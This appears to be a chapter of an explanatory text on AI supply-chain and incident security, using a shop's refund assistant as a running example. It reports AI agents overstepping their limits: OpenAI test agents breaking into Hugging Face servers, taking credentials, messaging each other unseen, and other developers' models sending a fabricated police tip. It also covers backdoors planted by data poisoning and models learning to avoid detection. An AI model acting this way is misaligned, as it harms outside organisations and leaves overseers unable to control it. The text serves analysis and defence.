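Security agencies are extending software inventories to AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) sets new minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which apply to AI software and to software that runs on a supplier's servers. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends further entries for AI systems, including a hash of the model's weights, the model's known weaknesses, how data flows through the system, and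 the model's lineage, which lists the earlier models it was developed from. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, an organisation could use the lineage to check whether its own model was fine-tuned from that one. The recommendations are voluntary, and naming a dataset in an inventory doesn't show whether a few hundred of its documents are malicious.

Signatures for models are newer than signatures for programs. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool that signs and checks models of any size and format. Google (2023) had argued that signing would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable. In PoisonGPT, researchers altered an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing, then published it under a name one letter different from the real developer's. A buyer could detect such a model by checking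 for the real developer's signature. Checking only that the model had a valid signature might not be enough, because an attacker could sign the altered model under their own name.

Developers can sign training data too. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes cryptographic records that reveal tampering with datasets and models. These would expose changes made after a dataset was compiled. But if an attacker publishes a malicious web page and a developer collects it, the signatures will still be valid because the page was already in the dataset when it was signed.

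### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses text taken mostly from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, often 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to try to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared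 in its input.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. A 0.1 per cent share would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data a hundredfold had little effect on the attack.

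Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they kept training one poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its language from English to German slowly weakened. They also studied only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, which would be a nuisance to the shop but would not let an attacker steal from it.

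A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps with smaller models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, trained the models further on clean data, and tested whether the resulting agents would run an attacker's command. They tried two kinds of trigger. With the more effective kind, the largest agent, which had 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other kind. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command and performed about as well as unpoisoned ones, so ordinary quality tests would have given no warning.

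Together, the two results do not show that 250 documents are enough to hijack an agent. A 0.1 per cent share of this training text is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. With about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those documents, the attack on the largest agent still sometimes worked, but far less reliably. Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments, though nobody has shown that the trend continues up to the size of the models companies sell.

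Clean training can also deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during fine-tuning, then deactivated it by training the model on clean data about people's preferences between answers. The same type of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoors almost unchanged, possibly because they were planted during pretraining, though the experiments also differed in other ways. A buyer therefore can't assume that later training has made a model safe.

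Developers have to choose between having more data and knowing where it came from. A collection of 13 trillion tokens might contain 13 billion documents, and a person checking one every second would need about 400 years to check them all. Automated filters can remove obvious junk, but a poisoned document may look like ordinary prose. A developer who used only licensed books and vetted websites would know the origin of every document, but the model would learn less about recent products, slang and the many subjects that only amateurs write about.

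The shop faces a smaller version of this choice when it fine-tunes its assistant on old emails. Customers wrote those emails, and one of them could have been a fraudster. Training only on staff replies would be safer but would teach the assistant less about how customers describe a broken mug. But because the shop has 40,000 emails rather than 13 billion documents, it can at least record who sent each one and leave out those from accounts it later blocked.

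Conventional developers also depend on strangers' work, but when they find a malicious component, they can usually remove it and rebuild the program in an afternoon. A model's developer who finds 250 malicious documents can delete them from the dataset in seconds, but removing their effect from the weights may require the expensive retraining or uncertain unlearning described earlier.

### Memorisation and differential privacy

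Training data can also leak from a model that has memorised it, meaning that the model can reproduce a passage almost word for word. This is most worrying when the passage contains someone's address or medical history. Researchers test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it continues with the original text.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Imagine training a model twice, once with a particular customer's email and once without it. The training method is differentially private if, for any outcome, such as the model later printing that customer's address,

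P(outcome with the email) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the email) + δ

and the same holds with the two cases exchanged. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4. If a model that never saw the email would print the address once in a million attempts, a model that did see it could do so at most about 7.4 times in a million.

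Ordinary training adjusts the weights by averaging corrections computed from many examples. Private training caps the size of each example's correction and adds random noise to the total. This limits how much the model can learn from any one customer's email, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn a rare fact that appears in only a few documents.

Google trained a model with one billion weights entirely in this way, with ε at most 2. Its report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares the model with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The scores are percentages.

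| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers say VaultGemma is as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The table probably overstates the loss caused by privacy alone, because VaultGemma used an older training recipe than Gemma 3. The large loss on general knowledge is still to be expected, because the privacy method suppresses rare details. For longer answers on science topics, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy of 39.5 per cent for VaultGemma and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B.

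In return, Google's researchers found no memorisation in VaultGemma when they tested about a million training samples, each with a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation, but they detected some in every ordinary Gemma model. The formal guarantee protects only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. Some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and for seven copies the general bound rises from a factor of e^2 (about 7) to e^14 (more than a million). A customer whose address appears in dozens of emails would get little formal protection, although the noise added in training might still prevent memorisation in practice.

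The US Census Bureau faced this trade-off when it used differential privacy to add noise to its 2020 census tables, and researchers who used figures for small towns complained about the loss of accuracy. Most companies, though, protect confidential records by controlling who can open them. The shop can do the same by keeping customers' addresses in the database, where the assistant looks them up for the right customer, and removing them from any emails it uses for training. Differential privacy is more useful when the model must learn from the private records themselves, such as a hospital's notes.

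### Hosted and downloadable models

The shop can rent a model that runs on a supplier's servers or download the weights and run its own copy. The supplier of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but it can also change the model without asking, which may invalidate the shop's tests. Every email the assistant reads also passes through the supplier's servers, so the shop has to trust the supplier's promises about who can see the text and how long the supplier keeps it.

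A downloaded model stays the same until the shop replaces it, and customers' emails can stay on the shop's own computers. But the shop has to buy or rent suitable hardware and keep the surrounding software patched. An attacker can also download the same weights and practise attacks on them without limits or monitoring. *VaultGemma* states that open weights make it considerably easier to extract memorised training data.

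The greatest drawback of a downloadable model is that its developer cannot recall it when somebody finds a serious flaw. The developer can publish a warning and a better version, but the old copies stay on other people's machines, as do the fine-tuned models that others have made from them. Installed software has always had this problem. The WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, because many organisations had not installed the patch. That patch, however, left the rest of Windows much as it was, while a shop that replaces its downloaded model gets a different model, which may handle ordinary complaints differently and needs fresh tests.

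The choice between a hosted and a downloaded model for the refund assistant depends on which failure the shop could handle better. A shop with no security staff may never hear of a flaw in a model it downloaded, so a hosted model is probably safer. A hospital that can't send patients' notes to another company may have to run its own model, and should then decide in advance who will watch for warnings. A hosted model that stays on a fixed version, where the supplier offers one, is a compromise, though the customer's text still goes to the supplier.

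### Theft of weights

A developer that offers only a hosted model can lose these advantages if someone steals the weights. The thief gets the complete model in a few files, can run it without the developer's filters, and can search it for private text or new attacks. The developer cannot disable a stolen model the way a company can cancel a stolen password. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online, and Meta could not get the copies back.

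Developers can protect model weights from theft much as companies have long protected source code and customer databases. They can limit the number of people with access, require a second person to approve any copy, and keep the weights on isolated machines. They can also limit outgoing traffic, which makes large models slow to copy. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second. At one megabyte a second, copying takes about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced both two-person approval and limits on outgoing traffic.

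These measures slow down the people who build the model. Researchers load weights many times a day to train, test and repair them. If 200 researchers each make two requests a day and wait ten minutes for each approval, they lose about 67 hours of work a day in total, and the approvers may tire, as Claude Code's users did. The developer could let researchers run experiments through an interface that never releases the weights. That suits researchers who only need the model's answers, but it hinders those who study its internal activity, including those trying to detect backdoors.

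Competition discourages developers from accepting these delays. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of expert opinion, points out that a developer who slows down to secure its weights bears the burden itself, while much of the benefit goes to society. The argument is strongest when the harm would fall on outsiders, as when a thief uses the model to write malware. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect their weights, since a competitor could sell the stolen model.

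### When many products depend on one model

Thousands of products may use the same model, so one flaw can affect all of them on the same day. Something similar happened in conventional IT on 19 July 2024, without any attacker, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

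CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Some customers had kept their CrowdStrike software one version behind as a precaution, but this did not help because the faulty file was a routine update to detection rules, which went to everyone.

A faulty update to a hosted model would also reach every customer, possibly with even less warning. Recovery could be quicker, since the supplier can restore the old model on its own servers without anyone visiting each shop. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how suddenly a hosted model can become unavailable, but an outage is obvious. If an update made a model slightly easier to persuade, thousands of refund assistants would keep working but pay out more money, and each shop might take weeks to notice.

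The shop could keep a second supplier's model ready. This would protect it well against an outage but less well against attacks, because some attacks work on several companies' models. The shop would also have to test both models and maintain two sets of instructions. Security staff have long debated the same choice for operating systems, because an office that runs only one kind can patch it quickly but may lose every machine to the same flaw. A small shop may do better to keep the web form running, which doesn't depend on any model.

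### Insurance for losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when customers' losses happen at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a £100,000 loss. It expects ten claims a year, totalling £1 million. If the losses are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than 0.2 per cent of years, so a reserve of £2 million is nearly always enough.

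Now suppose that all the shops use one model, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that costs every shop £100,000. The expected claims are still £1 million a year, but they arrive as a single bill of £100 million about once a century. If it costs the insurer 5 per cent a year to keep money in reserve, the premiums have to rise sharply:

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
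|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per shop | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Reserve | £2 million | £100 million |
| Cost of the reserve per shop | £100 | £5,000 |
| Premium before expenses and profit | £1,100 | £6,000 |

Real losses would fall between these extremes, because shops have different payment limits and use different models. The insurer may not know which model each shop uses, but inventories of AI components could help it find out. Insurers can also cap what they pay for any one event or exclude the risk, as they had already done in conventional cyber insurance. From 2023, the Lloyd's of London market required standalone cyber policies to exclude some large state-backed attacks.

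In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer might use such a clause because AI losses can be correlated and because it lacks past claims from which to set a price. General liability policies mainly cover claims that other people make against the policyholder. If the refund assistant falsely told a customer's employer that she had committed fraud, and she sued, a shop with the exclusion might have to pay for its own defence. Crime or cyber insurance would normally cover money that a fraudster takes from the shop, but it has its own exclusions. Even with these policies, the shop's residual risk therefore includes any loss they exclude.

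### Who should be responsible

When a loss isn't insured, the shop and its supplier may disagree about who should bear it. From September to November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about responsibility for 24 kinds of AI risk, from security flaws to unemployment. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers.

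For most of the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, typically with a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, but gave affected people only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar division in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients face the danger and engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Those industries have enforceable standards and established liability rules, which AI mostly lacks.

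Some experts disagreed about security. One argued that the company that deploys an AI system should be responsible for its vulnerabilities, because they lie in the whole system rather than the model, and that even ordinary software vendors are hard to hold responsible for their flaws. Saeri and colleagues think such disagreements are largely about values and that more data won't settle them. Their participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. The ratings reflect what these experts think is fair and don't measure which arrangement would prevent the most losses.

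For the refund assistant, it makes sense to divide responsibility according to who can act. The shop can't reasonably answer for a backdoor in the model, because it can't inspect 13 billion training documents, nor can the supplier reasonably answer for a missing limit when it doesn't know that the shop let the assistant pay £1,000 without a check. A contract could therefore require the supplier to announce changes, keep old versions available and report known flaws. A large bank could probably negotiate such terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the supplier's standard ones, so there is a case for regulators to set minimum terms.

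Saeri and colleagues also mention mandatory insurance as a way to make developers pay for harm that now falls on others. Such a requirement would be hard to introduce while insurers are excluding the same risk from their policies. Governments have dealt with this problem for nuclear accidents and terrorism by limiting what private insurers must pay and covering some of the largest losses themselves. If they did the same for AI, taxpayers would bear part of the risk and developers would have less reason to reduce it.

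## Faster attackers, agents that exceed their task, and incident response

Insurers rely largely on past losses to estimate future ones, but two developments have made this less reliable. Attackers now use AI, which can leave defenders less time to react. In 2026, AI agents being tested by their developers also broke into other organisations' systems without any attacker directing them.

### Attackers who use AI

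ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) summarises advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which says attackers are using AI to automate every stage of an intrusion. They exploit unpatched systems, badly configured networks and weak login checks. These weaknesses are familiar, as are the remedies, which include an inventory of the network, multi-factor authentication and patching. In August the NSA and other agencies had warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to gather information about Siemens industrial controllers, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

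It is harder to establish how much time AI saves an attacker. One useful figure comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Skilled human intruders sometimes move as fast, but they need sleep and can attack only a few targets at once. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

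### How long to test a patch

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. In 2021, they were already exploiting the Log4j flaw within hours of its disclosure. If AI makes such speed common, companies will have to reconsider the habit of testing a patch for a week before installing it.

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of an attack during a delay, with days in place of attempts. If the daily chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent, the chance over a week's delay is 0.7 per cent, rising to 13 per cent if the daily chance is 2 per cent. These daily rates are invented, as are the other figures in this example.

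Suppose an attack on the shop's web form would cost £40,000. An untested patch has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the form, which would cost £10,000 in lost business and overtime. A day of testing finds half of these faults, and a week finds them all. The table shows the combined expected loss from attacks and faulty patches.

| Chance of attack per day | Install at once | Test for one day | Test for a week |
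|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £500 | £290 | £279 |
| 0.5% | £500 | £450 | £1,379 |
| 2% | £500 | £1,050 | £5,275 |

Testing for a week is cheapest at the lowest rate, testing for a day at the middle rate, and installing immediately at the highest. But the result depends just as much on the cost of a bad patch. If a bad patch cost £200,000, as it might at a hospital, testing for a week would be cheapest at all three rates. The faulty CrowdStrike update showed that such losses are possible. If the shop could undo a bad patch within minutes, so that it cost only £1,000, installing immediately would always be cheapest. A company that expects faster attackers should therefore work on undoing patches quickly as well as installing them quickly.

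This works less well when the update is a new version of the assistant's model. Skilled testers might need three weeks, and at 2 per cent a day the chance of an attack in that time is about 35 per cent. The shop could install the new version at once and undo it if anything went wrong, but it might not notice that the model had become easier to persuade. Lowering the payment limit until the tests are finished would be better, because it reduces the loss from an attack whichever version is running.

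### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were looking for material to help them complete the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

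| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
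| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role. |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, and about eight weeks after its own staff first saw agents doing things they shouldn't. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from a conference talk by OpenAI, that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

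Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The staff on call in June correctly identified the cause of the alarm but treated it as a side effect of a test designed to produce attacks. In July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Both problems are familiar to ordinary security teams, because alarms during a planned penetration test are easy to dismiss and information about a slow intrusion is often split among teams that don't share it.

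### Delays at other developers

The Hugging Face case was discovered unusually quickly. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, gives longer delays for three others:

- Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that this went undetected for 72 days.
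- OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. The article lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, among the systems affected.
- Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

The first delay is the time to detection, the second the time to notification and the third the time to confirmation, so they can't be used to rank the companies. A company that looks hard for such incidents will also report more of them. By the executive's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and roughly half of them reached an outside party. The executive estimates that the true number is above 80, based on a personal tally of company reports and other documented cases.

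### Comparing agents with insiders

Companies already plan for harm by their own staff, which they call the insider threat. An employee who copies the customer database before leaving has a valid password, so a firewall doesn't stop her. Limited access, second approvals and monitoring help against her. They also help against AI agents, which start inside the organisation with working credentials too.

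Other defences against insiders, such as background checks and the threat of dismissal or prosecution, depend on motives that a model may not have. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write its account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and that it behaved somewhat cautiously. A conscientious employee who borrows a colleague's password to meet a deadline is a closer human parallel than a thief, but even that employee would normally know which rule they were breaking and would stop well before breaking into another company.

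OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both qualities are useful, but persistence makes any departure from the task more serious. In May, for example, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that depended on files it could not reach, and the agent kept looking for a way to get them. It should have given up, although an agent should keep trying when a task is merely difficult. The shop faces the same choice with its refund assistant. If the courier's website is down, a persistent assistant might find the delivery record elsewhere, while a less persistent one would pass the case to a clerk. The shop can accept some unnecessary handovers because each takes a clerk only a few minutes.

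Insiders also tend to work alone or with a few accomplices. The July break-in involved hundreds of agents, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell found this the most worrying part, because the agents together did things that none could have done alone. Monitoring agents one at a time could miss such cooperation.

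### Whether the failure was in the model or its containment

People who work on AI safety mostly treat these incidents as alignment failures, in which the models did not behave as their developers intended. Many security practitioners instead blame developers for neglecting basic precautions. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes a post by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the models "rogue". She argued that OpenAI had directed the models to do a task and given them access, and that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, the scoring rule used in training.

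CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The distinction matters when a company decides whether to spend money on containment or training. Better containment works whatever the cause of the behaviour, but it protects only the environment that has it. A company that improves training instead gets a benefit wherever the model is used, though nobody can confirm that it will work in every case. The essay in AI as Normal Technology argues that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research. That seems a fair reading of OpenAI's timeline, in which staff had several chances to stop the tests without new technology.

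### Realistic tests and harm to outsiders

OpenAI deliberately tested the model without the classifiers that normally block risky requests. It wanted to find out how dangerous the model could be, and a test with the classifiers on would have measured them too. Turning them off made the test more informative, but it also made the accident more likely, since OpenAI says its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe.

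Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar choice in tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave them internet access and disabled certain filters to see how they behaved under more demanding conditions. The models created false identities and attempted actions associated with cyberattacks, according to The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control*. Other cases were mistakes. Meta blamed a configuration error for giving a model internet access in an external test. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Better checks could prevent such mistakes without making the tests less realistic or useful.

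Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told The AZB that testers of traditional software could assume that activity in a test would stay there. That holds for most programs, but malware analysts have long faced the same problem as AI developers. Some malware does nothing unless it can reach the internet, so analysts may learn little if they disconnect it, but connecting it may help it attack strangers. They often connect it to a small imitation of the internet instead. An imitation is harder to build for an agent that can read and write, because the agent may need search results, documentation and working websites to complete its task. If the imitation is poor, the developer may underestimate what the agent can do on the real internet.

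The developer receives most of the benefit of a realistic test, while outsiders bear much of the possible harm. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the break-in to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. Aircraft makers reduce that risk by flying early tests over empty land. The shop can similarly test its assistant with invented customers and a copy of the payment tool that records payments without sending money. It would lose a little realism because it wouldn't see how the bank responds. A developer that wants to measure how well a model attacks unfamiliar systems would lose much more realism.

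In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that deal with this choice, which the NSA lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires that term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov. They advise developers to run tests on single-use infrastructure and to let agents reach only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. Developers should use AI systems to attack their own controls only where a straying agent could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes. This takes the decision away from the staff on call, but leaders can judge the risk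 only if someone tells them about the odd messages.

### Conventional incident response and where it falls short

An incident response plan sets out what an organisation will do when its defences fail. The October practices follow five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They draw on NIST's general guidance from 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, which treats incident response as part of everyday risk management. The table applies the phases to a break-in at the shop.

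| Phase | Web form | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Keep backups, logs and a list of people to call. | Also list every tool and account the assistant can use, and agree with the supplier who will provide evidence. |
| Detect | Watch for strange logins and network traffic. | Also watch the assistant's tool calls and changes in its behaviour. |
| Respond | Disconnect the server and copy its disk and memory. | Also revoke the assistant's access to every connected service. |
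| Recover | Restore a clean backup and install the patch. | Restore the software, then decide whether the same model is safe to use again. |
| Report | Tell affected customers and any authority the law requires. | Also tell the model's supplier, and anyone whose systems the assistant reached. |

Many of the additions address problems that more than 400 participants discussed at NIST's May 2026 workshop. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they thought isolating one machine might not stop an agent that can use several connected services. They also found incidents hard to reproduce, and noted that suppliers often hold the technical records a customer would need.

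NIST's account of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, concludes that response plans built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI. The agency plans to revise its incident guidance. According to MeriTalk, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. These incidents require different expertise, since a security team can investigate a stolen password but may need help explaining why a model gave dangerous advice when no intruder was involved. NIST has set no deadlines, so companies already using agents have to adapt the existing guidance themselves.

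### Incidents in which the AI system is the source

In a conventional incident, a computer system or its data is the target. The October practices add the "SI control incident", in which the AI system is the source because one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits on their task or the controls that keep people in charge. An event that comes close to this is a near miss.

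The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused. According to National Law Review, the agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if it follows an injected prompt or a planted backdoor. So if a hidden note in an email leads the shop's AI assistant to pay £400 to a fraudster, that is an ordinary security incident. If the assistant approves every refund unchecked to clear a backlog, against the shop's instructions and without any planted text, that would fit the idea of a control incident.

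At first, the shop would see only that too much money was leaving its account. It couldn't tell the two cases apart until somebody had read the emails that the model processed, and it would need to stop the payments either way. The definition is therefore more useful for working out what to fix afterwards than for deciding what to do in the first hour. The categories can also overlap, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which looks like a control incident from OpenAI's side and an ordinary intrusion from Hugging Face's.

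### Full logs and customers' privacy

To tell the two cases apart, the shop has to keep the text the model read. The agencies recommend time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter and that are detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's tool calls and reasoning. Conventional logs mostly record what an account did and when. The assistant's logs would contain whole emails, including home addresses and, from some customers, descriptions of the illness that stopped them returning a parcel on time.

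If the assistant handles 1,000 refund emails a day, someone who steals a 120-day log gets 120,000 emails, compared with 30,000 from a 30-day log. But if logs are deleted after 90 days, which TechRadar gives as a typical retention period for audit logs, a company notified of an incident after 84 days has six days to find and copy the evidence. If the notice arrives after four months, the evidence has already been deleted.

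The shop could keep a small record of each payment for a year and delete the emails after 30 days. That would protect customers and still show where the money went, but after a month the shop could no longer check whether an email contained a planted instruction. As a compromise, the shop could encrypt the full text of the emails, keep it for 120 days and let staff open it only during an investigation, with two people approving. This takes more work than deleting everything, and privacy law may still require a shorter period. National Law Review suggests that companies reconcile such logs with their privacy duties and retention schedules before an incident.

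Logs help only if someone can analyse them. Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis, The Record reports. Evidence of an attack looks much like an attack, so filters can block defenders during an incident, when they urgently need the analysis. The SANS Institute suggests that companies check in advance whether they could switch to a model they control if their supplier's model blocked the analysis. An open model running on the company's own machines would be enough, even if it was less capable.

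### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

Investigators of conventional IT break-ins have always had to choose between switching a machine off, which stops the damage but erases its memory, and leaving it on while they copy the memory. Suppose the shop's AI assistant is paying a fraudster £100 every two minutes, and a technician needs 20 minutes to copy the open conversations. Copying them first costs the shop another £1,000, but switching the assistant off first may destroy the only record of the model's input.

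The shop can avoid most of this by first revoking the assistant's payment credential. The payments stop within seconds, and the technician can then pause the assistant and copy its state. Honest customers have to wait for their refunds in the meantime. An agent with access to 30 services is harder to stop this way, because someone has to know about all 30 and revoke each credential. If they miss one, the agent may keep using it.

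For agents in training or tests, the agencies recommend shutting down the affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents, while preserving the model's weights and environment as far as the investigation needs them. Automatic shutdown is fast, but every false alarm interrupts useful work. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. OpenAI made the opposite mistake in June, when its staff let the test continue. Interrupting the test would have wasted some computing time, a small loss compared with the harm that followed. If a false alarm shut down a hospital system that staff rely on constantly, it could harm patients, so the hospital needs a way to suspend one function at a time.

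### Restoring a model with a flaw in its weights

After a conventional break-in, staff restore the system from a backup made before the intruder arrived, then patch the flaw that let the intruder in. Restoring an AI system's software works the same way. But if the harmful behaviour comes from the model's training, restoring a backup copy of the weights will not remove it. An older model might not have the flaw, but it may have others and will usually be less capable.

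OpenAI treated the weights as part of the problem. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, and it had secured the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also found another copy still in light use, which it shut down on 29 July. Stopping use of the model was practical because only a few staff used it. A supplier whose customers depended on a model would find this much harder, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed.

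Under the October practices, developers should rebuild from verified copies, check that monitors and shutdown controls work, and record the residual risk they accept before restarting. The practices also suggest replaying the incident against the strengthened controls. The developer can feed the recorded actions to the monitor and see whether it raises an alarm. This is easier than testing whether the model would misbehave again, which could take hundreds of runs. A successful replay shows that the new controls would have caught that incident, but they might still miss a different one.

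If the incident happened during training, recovery can make the model worse. OpenAI notes that the research agents in the July break-in had trained during the period when agents had unintended internet access and a way to leave each other messages. This doesn't show that training taught them the behaviour, but training rewards whatever helps a model finish its task. Penalising the behaviour is also risky, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the pattern that led to the incident nor make later incidents harder to detect. Conventional recovery doesn't carry this risk, because restoring a server doesn't involve training it.

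### Telling the people affected

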